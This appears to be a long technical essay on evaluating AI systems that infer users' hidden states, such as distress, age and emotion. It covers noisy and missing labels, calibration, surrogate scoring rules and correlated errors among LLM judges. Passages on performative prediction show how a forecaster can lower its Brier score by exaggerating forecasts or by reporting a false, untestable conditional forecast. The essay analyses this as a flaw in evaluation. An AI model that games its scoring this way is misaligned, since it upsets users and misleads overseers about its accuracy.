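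In the post that contained its estimates of suicidal conversations, OpenAI reported that its experts agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether the chatbot's response was desirable. Two clinicians can agree that a reply was kind and sensible while disagreeing about whether the user was in danger, so this figure doesn't measure how well clinicians judge users' states or how often they would agree about distress.

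Even for responses, agreement of 71% to 77% is hard to interpret without knowing how many responses the clinicians approved. Suppose two clinicians agree on 74% of responses. If each approves half of them, chance would produce 50% agreement, and kappa is (0.74 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.48. If each approves 80%, chance would produce 68% agreement, and kappa is 0.19.

### Construct validity

Psychologists call the state that a test is meant to measure a *construct*. A test has *construct validity* to the extent that its results really reflect that state and not something else. Since nobody can compare the results with the state itself, researchers look for several kinds of indirect evidence. For a measure of frustration, they would ask whether

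- it gives the same result when nothing about the user has changed
- it agrees with other ways of measuring frustration
- it differs from measures of other things, such as rudeness
- it predicts what frustrated people tend to do, such as giving up on a task.

The observers' labels for gratitude in the customer service study easily pass the first test, if agreement between observers counts as getting the same result. They do much worse on the second, because the customers often did not report gratitude. The labels are therefore a poor measure of whether the customer felt grateful, though they may be a valid measure of whether a message contains thanks.

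In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026) had three models from OpenAI and Google repeatedly assess the same call-centre conversations on 213 measures of the user's state and related qualities. Only 31 measures met their criteria for repeatability. If a system rates a caller's stress differently each time it processes the same recording, a higher rating doesn't show that the caller has become more stressed. Some unstable measures became stable when the researchers averaged the results. These measures may still be useful for studying many calls afterwards, but not for deciding how to respond to one caller.

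Repeatability alone is weak evidence that a measure is accurate, because a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees also gives repeatable readings. Agreement with a different kind of measure is better evidence. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, compared automatic classifications of conversations with survey answers from around 400 users. Users who said they considered ChatGPT a friend were more likely to have conversations that the software classified as showing affection or seeking support. This is some evidence that the classifications reflect something real, although it comes only from users who chose to fill in the survey.

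A classifier can flag one group more often than another and still be too unreliable for judging individuals. Suppose 10% of users consider ChatGPT a friend, and a classifier flags 30% of them and 15% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 users, it flags 30 who consider ChatGPT a friend and 135 who don't. Although it flags the first group at twice the rate of the second, 82% of the users it flags don't consider ChatGPT a friend. Phang and colleagues describe their classifiers as a source of descriptive statistics, not as a precise account of individual interactions.

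### Brier scores against proxy labels

F1, kappa and concordance do not test probabilities, and neither does the error rate for age prediction. F1 and kappa compare yes-or-no labels, and concordance compares ratings on a scale. If a model labels 100 posts "joy" and the writers agree about 38 of them, its F1 is the same whether it was 38% confident each time, which would be calibrated to the writers' labels, or 95%. So the low scores for reading emotions don't show whether a model's probabilities would be good or poor, and high scores wouldn't either.

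A calibration test also has to include the cases the model gets wrong, which some studies of emotion reasonably leave out. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) started with 6,800 event descriptions whose writers had named their own emotion. To study how models process emotions internally, they analysed only the descriptions for which a model had chosen the writer's emotion, at least 2,700 for each model. A calibration test on those cases would give the best score to a model that was 100% confident every time.

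Kothe and colleagues calculated Brier scores. Their participants took an implicit association test, in which people sort words as quickly as possible into categories such as "trapped" and "me". The researchers recorded brain activity, eye movements and facial expressions, and trained a statistical model to estimate a probability from the recordings. The test had two versions, one about psychosis and one about entrapment, a feeling of being trapped that researchers associate with depression and suicide.

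| Target | People | What the label recorded | Brier score before calibration | After calibration (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrapment | 39 | Self-reports over one week, split at the median | 0.249 | 0.228 (0.190–0.267) |
| Psychosis | 34 | Clinically documented history | 0.242 | 0.227 (0.180–0.275) |

Before calibration, most of the forecasts must have been close to 50%, since a constant 50% scores 0.25. The researchers multiplied the log-odds of all the forecasts by a single factor, estimated from participants held out of the training data. A positive factor makes forecasts more or less extreme without changing their order, so the improvement came from the reliability term. The calibrated scores correspond to a skill of only about 0.08 for entrapment and 0.09 for psychosis. Both intervals include 0.25, so the study is too small to rule out that the forecasts are no better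 than a constant 50%.

The entrapment forecasts were only indirectly about whether someone felt trapped. For a week before the test, participants answered questions on their phones three times a day, including six about entrapment and defeat. The researchers added up the six ratings each time, averaged the totals over the week, and classed everyone above the sample's median of 1.87 as "high". A forecast of 70% therefore meant a 70% chance that the person's average was above 1.87. Someone with an average of 1.9 counted as high and someone with 1.8 as low, although they had reported almost the same levels of entrapment and defeat. In a more severely depressed group, the median would be higher and the person with 1.9 might count as low.

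Kothe and colleagues wanted an alternative to self-report because patients may conceal their symptoms, but had to use self-reports to score the entrapment forecasts. If a participant felt trapped but hid it on the phone, a model that detected the feeling from their brain activity would be marked wrong.

The researchers acknowledge that they have not yet validated their entrapment measure. They argue that the forecasts should have done worse if the measure were poor, so better-than-chance results are indirect evidence that it measures something real. That is reasonable, but it could be measuring something other than entrapment. All six participants without depression were in the low group, so the model might have been detecting depression. When the researchers repeated the analysis with only the 33 depressed patients, the model separated the high and low groups even better. A simple difference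 between patients and healthy people therefore can't explain the result, but the model may still have been detecting how severe the patients' depression was.

The psychosis labels came from clinical records and did not depend on what participants said that week. But they showed whether someone had ever had psychosis, not whether they had symptoms during the test. The researchers also chose 17 people with such a history and 17 without, so the base rate was 50%. A calibrated forecast of 70% in the study means odds of 7 to 3. In a population where only 1% have a history of psychosis, the same recording would justify odds of 7/3 × 1/99, which is a probability of about 2%.

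## How wrong and missing labels distort the result

Suppose each user either is or isn't distressed, and an annotator's label is usually right but sometimes wrong. Scoring forecasts against such labels changes which probability gets the best score, in addition to adding noise that averages out over many users.

Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, describe a faulty label by two error rates. The first, *e1*, is the chance that the label is "absent" when the state is present. The second, *e0*, is the chance that it is "present" when the state is absent. If a user has a chance *p* of being distressed, a label of "present" can arise in two ways. Either the user is distressed and the annotator notices, which has a chance of (1 − *e1*)*p*, or the user is calm and the annotator makes a mistake, which has a chance of *e0*(1 − *p*). The total is

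*q* = *e0* + (1 − *e0* − *e1*)*p*.

If annotators miss 20% of distressed users and wrongly label 5% of calm ones as distressed, a user whose true chance of distress is *p* has a chance *q* = 0.05 + 0.75*p* of being labeled distressed. A true chance of 90% becomes 72.5% in the labels, and a true chance of 1% becomes 5.75%. *p* and *q* are equal only at 20%. If the two error rates add up to 1, *p* drops out of the formula and the labels contain no information about distress.

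The expected penalty for reporting *r* is now (*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), by the same algebra that proves the Brier score proper, so the best report is *q*. A forecaster that honestly reports 90% incurs an extra penalty of (0.9 − 0.725)² = 0.0306, which the Brier split counts as miscalibration. At 1%, the extra penalty is 0.0023. On a reliability diagram, its high forecasts look too high and its very low ones too low, which is the usual pattern for an overconfident forecaster. The resolution term also shrinks to 0.75², or 56%, of its true value, so the forecaster seems worse at telling users apart than it is.

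A forecaster that imitates the annotators gets the best Brier score when their labels are used as the outcomes. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users each have a 90% chance of being distressed and the other 900 each have a 1% chance.

| Forecasts for the two groups | Expected Brier score against the truth | Expected Brier score against the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: 90% and 1% | **0.0179** | 0.0738 |
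| Imitator: 72.5% and 5.75% | 0.0230 | **0.0687** |

The imitator has no extra information about distress, only about how often annotators err. Labelling more users would make the wrong ranking more certain, because the bias stays the same while chance variation shrinks. A company can correct the score if it knows both error rates, but it usually doesn't.

### Recalibrating on faulty labels

A company whose labels show its 90% forecasts coming true only 72.5% of the time will be tempted to lower them. If the labels miss 20% of true cases and wrongly mark 5% of false ones as true, recalibrating to them would move every forecast into the range from 5% to 80%. A helpline banner with a threshold of 2% would then appear for every user.

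False positives distort the results most when a state is rare. If 0.15% of users are suicidal, the same annotators would label 5.1% as suicidal, and only about one in 43 of those labels would be right.

Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, measured how wrong labels affect calibration on four datasets about matters such as income and credit. They trained models on the original labels, simulated two to four fallible annotators, and recalibrated the models to the annotators' average answers. The calibration error against the original labels increased in eleven of the twelve combinations of dataset and recalibration method, and barely changed in the twelfth. On the income data, it rose from 6.6 percentage points to between 9.2 and 12.3, depending on the method.

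Another test used real human mistakes, from photographs that three annotators had each classified. Recalibrating a model to the annotators' answers cut its calibration error from 2.8 to 0.5 points when measured against the same kind of answers, but increased the error when measured against the dataset's reference labels. A company that had only the annotators' answers would have reported a clear improvement.

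Faulty labels in training can have a similar effect. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), the confidence of classifiers trained on clean labels exceeded their accuracy by 6.6 points on average. When 20% of the labels were wrong, the classifier's confidence was 12.3 points below its accuracy. With 10% wrong labels, it was 4.6 points below, yet the expected calibration error was 6.4%, close to the clean models' 7.0%, because that measure doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Each noise level was run only once. The wrong labels also affected both training and calibration, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

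*LWCal* (2026) proposes giving less weight to calibration labels that contradict the model's own score. This makes sense if the model is usually right when it disagrees with a label. With hidden states, however, a model may give a 95% probability of distress and the user may then say they are fine. The method would treat the user's answer as the likely mistake, which is a poor assumption when testing whether the model can be trusted.

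### Error rates that differ between groups

The formula assumes that annotators are equally likely to err about everyone in the same state. *Peer Loss Functions* (Liu and Guo, 2020) states this assumption explicitly, saying that the error rate may depend on the true label but on nothing else about the case. Annotators of emotion probably violate it. For example, Li and colleagues found that readers who differed demographically from a post's author missed more of the author's emotions than demographically similar readers did.

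Suppose a system gives users in two groups a 70% probability of distress, and 70% of the users in each group are distressed. Annotators miss 10% of distressed users in group A but 40% in group B, perhaps because they are less familiar with how people in group B write. They also label 5% of calm users in each group as distressed.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast and true share | 70% | 70% |
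| Share labelled distressed | 64.5% | 43.5% |
| Extra penalty for honest forecasts | 0.003 | 0.070 |
| Expected Brier score against the labels | 0.232 | 0.316 |

The system's forecasts are equally good for both groups, but they look much worse for group B. Calibrating within each group normally keeps an overall average from hiding errors about one group. Here it would make group B's forecasts worse by lowering them to 43.5%, well below the true share.

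That change can keep people from getting help. For example, a counsellor might call every user whose forecast of distress is above 40%. After recalibration on the labels, users with a true 60% chance of distress get a forecast of 56% in group A and 38% in group B, so the counsellor calls only those in group A. An auditor using the same labels would find the system perfectly calibrated for both groups.

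### Labels that are missing

Many users never receive a label, and those who do are rarely a random sample. With age prediction, the users who have a reason to ask for a selfie check are mostly adults whom the system treats as minors, and OpenAI's announcement describes no equivalent check for minors whom it treats as adults.

Suppose the system gives 1,000 accounts a 70% chance of belonging to a minor, and 700 of them do. It puts all 1,000 in the teen version. If 60% of the adults and 2% of the minors then take an age check, and it identifies them correctly, the checked group contains 180 adults and 14 minors. Minors make up only 7% of this group, so a calibrated forecast of 70% looks ten times too high. If the company recalibrated on these checks, it would move most of the minors into the adult version.

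Suppose the system gives another 10,000 accounts a 10% chance of belonging to a minor and treats them all as adults' accounts. About 1,000 of them belong to minors, but if nobody in this group verifies their age, none of these errors is recorded.

Counting everyone without a label as "absent" would not solve the problem, because it would label every unchecked minor an adult and so raise *e1* to 98% in the first group and 100% in the second.

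Missing labels can even reverse what a model learns. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, studied models that look for acute heart disease in electrocardiograms (ECGs). Only an invasive test can confirm the disease, and doctors decide who gets the test. The study measured AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the outcome above one without it. Guessing would score 0.5. Three models trained on tested patients scored 0.740 to 0.770 among tested patients, but only 0.381 to 0.478, worse than guessing, among untested patients.

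Schubert and colleagues suggest this happens because doctors test a patient with a normal ECG only if something else worries them, such as the patient's symptoms. Tested patients with normal ECGs are therefore unusually likely to be ill, and a model that has only the ECG learns to associate normal readings with illness. The comparison is imperfect because the outcome among tested patients was an operation to restore blood flow, while among untested patients it was a serious cardiac event or death within 30 days. But models trained on types of the disease that show up on an ECG still scored 0.680 to 0.709 among untested patients, so the change of outcome is unlikely to explain the whole result.

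The same could happen with distress. If a user's messages are calm, a company's clinicians might assess that user only when a friend has reported a concern. Many of the calm users they assess would then be in danger, and a model trained on those assessments could learn to treat calm messages as a warning sign.

### Weighting by the chance of being checked

If the chance of being checked depends only on things the company can observe, it can correct the bias by weighting. Each checked user counts as one divided by their chance of being checked, so someone with a 10% chance stands in for ten people. The estimated Brier score for *n* users is

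(1/*n*) × sum over checked users of (*r* − *y*)² / (chance of being checked).

Suppose 1,000 users get a 70% forecast of distress, and a company uses a pop-up to ask them whether they are distressed. Of the 500 who write at night, 450 are distressed, and 10% of the 500 answer. Of the 500 who write by day, 250 are distressed, and half of the 500 answer. If distressed and calm users are equally likely to answer within each group, the company gets 45 yeses from 50 night users and 125 from 250 day users. That is 170 out of 300, or 57%. Counting each night answer ten times and each day answer twice gives 700 out of 1,000, the true 70%. This weighting also lowers the Brier score from 0.263 to the correct 0.21.

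Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, combine such weights with a model that predicts the loss for unlabelled cases, and extend the method to a new population. Like simple weighting, their method assumes that having a label is unrelated to the outcome among people who look alike in the data, and that everyone has some chance of getting a label.

No one can test the first assumption directly from the data. Suppose 8% of distressed night users answer the pop-up and 28% of calm ones do. The overall response rate is still 10%, but the 50 answers contain 36 yeses instead of 45, and the weighted share falls to 61%. A company that saw only the answers could not tell whether its distressed users were less likely to answer or its forecasts were too high. Age checks violate the assumption more severely, because whether people verify their age depends on how old they really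 are. Weights of 1/0.6 for adults and 1/0.02 for minors would recover the true 70%, but calculating them requires knowing how many unchecked accounts belong to minors.

A company can at least partly check the second assumption by looking for kinds of users who never get a label. Weighting can't fix a violation, because those users have no labeled cases to weight. *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (2025) describes methods that focus on people for whom the data do overlap. Such an estimate can be sound for those people but leaves out the rest, which in the age example includes every minor whom the system treated as an adult. Very small chances of getting a label also cause trouble, because if one user in 1,000 answers, a single careless tick counts as 1,000 people.

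When a random sample of all users is invited to be checked, each user's chance of being invited is known, but their chance of accepting is not. A minor who enjoys the adult version would presumably decline.

### Labels that the forecast has influenced

A forecast can also change the label it is later scored against, most simply when an annotator sees the forecast first. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston. Some saw labels suggested by GPT-4 and others saw none. On the New York excerpts, which concerned the pandemic and vaccination, GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the majority labels of unassisted annotators and 0.79 against those of annotators who had seen its suggestions. For the label "stress, fear and uncertainty", F1 rose from 0.67 to 0.88.

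Some suggestions may have helped the annotators notice things they would otherwise have missed, so the assisted labels were not necessarily worse. But we can't tell from the higher F1 how often this happened, because F1 also rises when annotators accept a wrong suggestion. A company has the same problem if it scores a distress alert system against the verdicts of staff who reviewed the system's alerts.

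Users may defer to a system too, even about their own feelings. *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018) reports an experiment in which 64 people saw data from a sensor measuring their skin's electrical activity. The system presented the data as a sign of being "stressed", as a sign of being "alert and engaged", or without interpretation. The interpretation significantly influenced the emotions people perceived in themselves, and some overrode their own judgement because they believed the system had privileged information. So if a chatbot tells a user "you seem upset" and then asks whether they are, a "yes" is weak evidence that the forecast was right. The remark may have upset the user, or only changed how they describe themselves.

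Psychologists call it *measurement reactivity* when measuring a state changes the state or people's reports of it. Most of the evidence concerns behaviour, and the effects are small. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests and found that asking people whether they would do something increased the behaviour by about a quarter of a standard deviation. A later meta-analysis, *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, found an increase of 0.14 standard deviations for students and only 0.05 for other people. *The mere-measurement effect of patient-reported outcomes* (Long, Huberts and colleagues, 2025) found that health questionnaires made outcomes such as attending a check-up about 17% more likely, but only one of the nine studies measured a perception instead of a behaviour.

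Evidence is mixed on whether asking people about their feelings changes those feelings. *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment* found no systematic trend in people's moods and suicidal thoughts as they answered repeated questions about them. This suggests that repeated questions don't steadily shift feelings on average, although a change caused by the first question would not appear as a trend. An average change of zero can also hide opposite effects in different people. In interviews for *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments*, some participants said that repeated surveys had reduced their suicidal thoughts, while others said the thoughts had become more frequent or intense.

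Putting a feeling into words may also weaken it. In *Can words heal?* (Constantinou, Van Den Houte and colleagues, 2014), 61 students viewed pleasant and unpleasant pictures and reported weaker feelings when they had to label the pictures. But labeling a picture's content weakened feelings as much as labeling emotions did, so the students may simply have been distracted.

### Scoring forecasts that change their outcome

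Researchers call a forecast *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models one kind of influence by letting the true chance drift towards the forecast. If the chance would have been *p* without a forecast, then after a forecast of *r* it becomes

α*r* + (1 − α)*p*,

where α is the strength of the influence. Suppose 70% of a group of users would be upset if the chatbot made no remark, and α is 0.3. If the chatbot tells each of them that there is a 70% chance they are upset, the share stays at 70% and the expected Brier score is 0.21. If it tells them 85%, the share rises to 74.5% and the expected score improves to 0.201, the best available. Telling everyone 100% scores 0.21, the same as honesty.

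The exaggeration lowers the Brier score because it makes the outcome more predictable, which reduces the score by more than the 10.5-point miss raises it. The reliability term would show that gap, but a system trained to minimise the Brier score would still learn to exaggerate and so upset more people.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that every strictly proper score has this weakness in some situations. In their simulations with a version of the Brier score, errors of more than 5% to 10% were common. For yes-or-no questions, they show how to design scores that make the best report arbitrarily close to honest, provided the forecast's influence is limited. No score can do this when there are three or more possible outcomes, such as anger, sadness and fear.

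When a forecast affects the outcome, several different forecasts can also be accurate. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper publishes the probability of a bank run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. A published forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would become the actual probability of a run. Calibration gives no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, even though it makes a run least likely. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes the general point that calibrated forecasts are always achievable in such settings but not always desirable.

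Sometimes no forecast can be accurate, because the forecast itself affects the outcome. Suppose a user has a 60% chance of still being distressed tomorrow, or 20% if a counsellor calls, and the company arranges a call whenever the forecast is above 40%. Any forecast above 40% is too high, because the call reduces the chance to 20%. Any forecast of 40% or less is too low, because without a call the chance stays at 60%.

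*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) recommends a separate forecast for each possible response, such as 60% without a call and 20% with one. Both numbers can be right, provided the forecast affects the user only through the call.

However, Boeken and colleagues also prove that ordinary proper scores generally fail to reward honesty about such pairs, because only one of the two forecasts can be checked against an outcome. If a call would raise another user's chance of distress from 60% to 95%, a forecaster could report the honest 95% with a call and a false 99% without one. The company would make the call because it seems to help, and the 99% would never be tested. The forecaster's expected penalty would be 0.0475, instead of 0.24 for honest forecasts.

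For a mild state such as frustration, the company can avoid most of this by recording the forecast, then asking the user before the chatbot acts on it. It can't reasonably delay help for someone who may be suicidal just to get a cleaner label.

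## Scoring against several fallible observers

If a company knows how often its labels are wrong, it can correct the Brier score so that the errors cancel out on average. Sometimes it can work out the error rates from the observers' answers alone, without knowing which users were distressed. Liu and Chen combine these steps in a method that comes close to measuring accuracy without ground truth, as long as the observers make their mistakes independently.

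### Correcting the score

Write *S*(*r*, 1) = (1 − *r*)² for the Brier penalty on a report *r* when the state is present, and *S*(*r*, 0) = *r*² for the penalty when it is absent. A *surrogate scoring rule* replaces them with penalties that depend on the label. If the label is "present", the penalty is

[(1 − *e0*) *S*(*r*, 1) − *e1* *S*(*r*, 0)] / (1 − *e0* − *e1*),

and if the label is "absent", it is

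[(1 − *e1*) *S*(*r*, 0) − *e0* *S*(*r*, 1)] / (1 − *e0* − *e1*).

Suppose a user really is distressed. The label is "present" with probability 1 − *e1* and "absent" with probability *e1*, so the average penalty is the first expression times 1 − *e1* plus the second times *e1*. The coefficients of *S*(*r*, 0) are −*e1*(1 − *e1*) and +*e1*(1 − *e1*), which cancel. The coefficients of *S*(*r*, 1) add up to (1 − *e1*)(1 − *e0*) − *e1e0*, which equals 1 − *e0* − *e1*. Dividing by the denominator leaves *S*(*r*, 1). The same steps give *S*(*r*, 0) for a calm user. The corrected score therefore averages to the score against the ground truth, and honest forecasts are again the best ones. The proof does not depend on the Brier score's formula, so the correction also works for the logarithmic score.

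With *e1* = 0.2 and *e0* = 0.05, a 90% forecast gets a penalty of −0.203 if the label is "present" and 0.863 if it is "absent". For distressed users, these average to 0.8 × (−0.203) + 0.2 × 0.863 = 0.01, the true penalty. For calm users, they average to 0.05 × (−0.203) + 0.95 × 0.863 = 0.81, again the true penalty. The negative penalty offsets the large penalty that a good forecast gets each time the annotators miss a distressed user.

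The correction makes the score noisier. For a group of users with the same forecast, the variance of the penalty is

*q*(1 − *q*) × [*S*(*r*, 1) − *S*(*r*, 0)]² / (1 − *e0* − *e1*)²,

where *q* is the chance of a "present" label. As the labels get closer to guesswork, the denominator approaches zero and the variance grows without limit. The table shows how many labelled users a company needs to match the precision of one user whose state it knows.

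| *e1* | *e0* | If 90% of users are distressed | If 0.15% of users are suicidal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 4 | 58 |
| 30% | 30% | 16 | 877 |
| 40% | 40% | 68 | about 4,000 |

For rare states, a small mistake about the error rates does even more damage than noise. At a true share of 0.15%, the annotators in the first row label 5.11% of users as suicidal. The correction in effect estimates the true share as (5.11% − *e0*) / (1 − *e0* − *e1*). If the company believes *e0* is 4% when it is actually 5%, it estimates 1.5%, ten times the true share. If it believes *e0* is 6%, it estimates −1.2%.

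### Working out the error rates

Suppose three observers, picked at random from a large pool, label each user. Their errors are independent given the state, which means that if one observer misses a distressed user, the others are no more likely to miss that user too. Let *m* be the base rate. Then the share of users whom one observer labels "present", the share whom two observers both label "present", and the share whom all three do are

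*c*₁ = *m*(1 − *e1*) + (1 − *m*)*e0*

*c*₂ = *m*(1 − *e1*)² + (1 − *m*)*e0*²

*c*₃ = *m*(1 − *e1*)³ + (1 − *m*)*e0*³.

The company can count all three shares, and the equations have three unknowns. For example, the shares might be 0.275, 0.19375 and 0.15369. If the observers were guessing, two of them would both say "present" for only 0.275², or 7.6%, of users. In this example, they both say it for 19.4%. If their errors are independent, only the users' real states can explain the difference.

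To solve the equations, calculate

(*c*₃ − *c*₁*c*₂) / (*c*₂ − *c*₁²) = 0.85 and (*c*₁*c*₃ − *c*₂²) / (*c*₂ − *c*₁²) = 0.04.

The numbers 1 − *e1* and *e0* have a sum of 0.85 and a product of 0.04, so they must be 0.80 and 0.05. The observers miss 20% of distressed users and wrongly label 5% of calm ones as distressed. The base rate of distress is (0.275 − 0.05)/0.75, or 30%.

Liu, Wang and Chen (2023) prove in *Surrogate Scoring Rules* that a fourth observer adds nothing to the solution, because the first three shares already determine how often four observers will agree. In the example, all four should say "present" for 12.3% of users. If a company found a very different figure, it would know that one of the assumptions is false.

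The observers can also be forecasters, including other AI systems. The method randomly turns each of their forecasts into a label, so a 70% forecast has a 70% chance of becoming "present". When scoring one forecaster, it uses only labels drawn from the others' forecasts.

The observers' answers alone fit two solutions. The same three shares would arise if 70% of users were distressed and the observers applied the label "distressed" to only 5% of them but to 80% of calm users. This is the first solution with "present" and "absent" swapped, and more answers cannot rule it out. Choosing between the two requires one outside fact, such as that fewer than half of all users are distressed. The same assumption is safe for suicidal intent but not for frustration among people who contact customer support. For frustration, it would be safer to assume that observers do better than chance, which means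 that their two error rates add up to less than 1. The rates add up to 0.25 in the first solution and to 1.75 in the swapped one.

The method requires more outside knowledge when there are more categories. Distinguishing anger, sadness and fear takes eight equations, which have six solutions, one for each way of assigning the names. The company would have to know which emotion is the most common and which is the least common.

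### Tests on questions with known answers

Researchers can test the method only where they know the true answers, because they have to run it without those answers and then check its results against them. Liu and Chen used seven sets of people's yes-or-no judgements. The table shows one set for each kind of question.

| Question | Real *e1* and *e0* | Estimated *e1* and *e0* |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals of US states | 53%, 23% | 51%, 19% |
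| General knowledge | 49%, 45% | 35%, 31% |
| Whether a skin lesion is of a given kind | 29%, 43% | 13%, 29% |
| Prices of artworks | 26%, 67% | 23%, 59% |

The method did well on capitals. It also showed that people were usually wrong about artworks in one of the two price classes, which a majority vote would have hidden. But it did not overestimate an error rate in any of the seven sets, and its estimate of the first error rate for skin lesions, the task most like judging a person's hidden condition, was less than half the real value. This pattern would appear if observers tended to make mistakes on the same cases, because the equations treat shared mistakes as correct answers. Liu and Chen leave correlated errors to future work.

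The later paper by Liu and colleagues compared surrogate scores with real Brier scores in 14 datasets, half of them from forecasting tournaments on subjects such as geopolitics. The correlation between forecasters' surrogate and real scores was above 0.8 in nine datasets. But the surrogate scores were about 20% too low, which made forecasters look more accurate than they were. Multiplying the scores by 1.25 would roughly fix this, but the researchers could calculate that factor only because they had the real scores.

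Ranking forecasters is easier than measuring their accuracy. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) used surrogate scores to select the forecasters who appeared most accurate, then averaged only their predictions. Over 14 datasets, this gave an average Brier score of 0.113 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.145 for averaging everyone. A method that modelled the unknown truth statistically was almost perfect on two sets of questions about state capitals. On three other datasets it did worse than saying 50% every time, probably because the answers did not fit its assumptions. Nobody could have identified those three datasets without the true answers.

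In *Replication Markets*, Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020) also tested the method where most answers will never be known. They asked people to predict whether published social science findings would hold up in a repeat study. The wider project covered about 3,000 publications but planned only about 250 repeat studies, so the researchers awarded monthly prizes by surrogate score. They acknowledge that they cannot say much about whether they found the real experts. Survey answers weighted by surrogate score correlated strongly with prices in a betting market on the same findings, which is encouraging, but survey respondents and bettors can share a mistaken belief about which findings are solid.

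### Observers who share a misreading

Suppose three observers all read a sarcastic "thanks a lot" as gratitude and misread every similar message the same way. They always agree, so *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ are equal, and the equations give error rates of zero. The surrogate score is then the ordinary Brier score against their labels, including the mistaken ones. The fourth-observer check does not detect these mistakes if the fourth observer reads sarcasm the same way.

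The method does detect when the observers give every user the same label. If they call every user grateful, for example, the error rates in the solution add up to 1, which shows that the labels contain no information. The method doesn't detect a shared misreading, because the labels still vary from one message to the next.

This can happen even when the observers sometimes disagree. Suppose 30% of users are distressed, but a third of those write messages that look exactly like those of calm users. Each observer independently misses 10% of the users who show their distress and labels 5% of everyone else as distressed. The equations then fit perfectly with a base rate of 20% and a miss rate of 10%, and the fourth-observer check also succeeds, even though each observer actually misses 38% of distressed users.

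This can reverse the ranking of two systems. In the table, one system detects only visible distress, while the other identifies every distressed user, perhaps from things they said months ago.

| System | Average surrogate score | Brier score against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% for users who show distress, 0% for the rest | **0** | 0.10 |
| 100% for every distressed user, 0% for the rest | 0.10 | **0** |

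The first system gets a perfect surrogate score because it misses the same things the observers do. Liu and Chen rule this out in their proof by also assuming that the forecaster's errors are independent of the observers' errors, given the truth. A model that reads the same messages as the observers probably violates that assumption.

More observers and more users would not change the table. The equations divide users into two groups within which the observers' answers are independent. These groups need not be "distressed" and "calm", and in this example they are "looks distressed" and "looks calm". When observers all read the same text, their agreement may reflect the emotion the user expressed rather than the one the user felt. In the customer service study, for example, observers agreed almost perfectly about gratitude that customers often did not report.

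A company could try observers with different evidence, such as the user, a reader of the conversation and a friend. If the same three observers answer yes or no in every case and have different error rates, there are seven unknowns: two error rates for each observer and the base rate. The frequencies of the eight possible answer patterns sum to one, so they provide seven independent values, enough to solve for the unknowns. This should work better for frustration than for suicidal intent, which a user may deny and also hide from the other two observers.

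### Language models as observers

The cheapest way to get several observers is to ask several language models, but their errors tend to coincide. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that judged which of two chatbot replies was better. Their main panel had ten judges, made by giving each of five small open-weight models two different prompts. If the average correlation between the errors of *n* judges is ρ, the panel gives about as precise an estimate of the average error rate as

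*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

independent judges. With ρ = 0.206, ten judges are worth about 3.5.

More capable models were more accurate, but their errors were less independent. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on 91% to 93% of the pairs in one test. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56 and coincided 7.7 times as often as independent errors would, so the three together were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different companies hardly helped, since their errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. By contrast, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a higher correlation between models from the same developer. It also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors.

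These numbers may not apply to judging distress, since choosing between replies is a different task. But the comparison with human labels gives a similar result. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested language models and a more specialised kind of automated judge, and found that the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The language models also repeated nearly all of one specialised judge's confident errors. The human raters disagreed on some cases, so some of these "errors" may be problems with the labels rather than the automated judgments.

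Mixing strong and weak models reduces the problem. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the small models. Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the panel's effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three best models (91.5% against 93.3%), but the mixed panel could still be better for surrogate scoring, because the method can correct independent errors but not shared ones. All the models would still miss distress that doesn't show in the text.

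The researchers recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of examples with trusted answers. But if a company had a fair sample of users whose real state it knew, it could measure the error rates directly and would not need the three equations.

Another approach assumes nothing about whether the judges' errors are independent. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) works out every set of error rates that is logically consistent with the judges' answers, including sets in which the errors coincide. This usually gives a range instead of a single estimate, but disagreement between judges narrows the range. If two judges give different labels to 30% of users, at least one of them is wrong about each of those users, so at least one judge has an overall error rate of 15% or more. Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, because two judges who always agree could both be wrong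 every time.

### Truth serums and peer prediction

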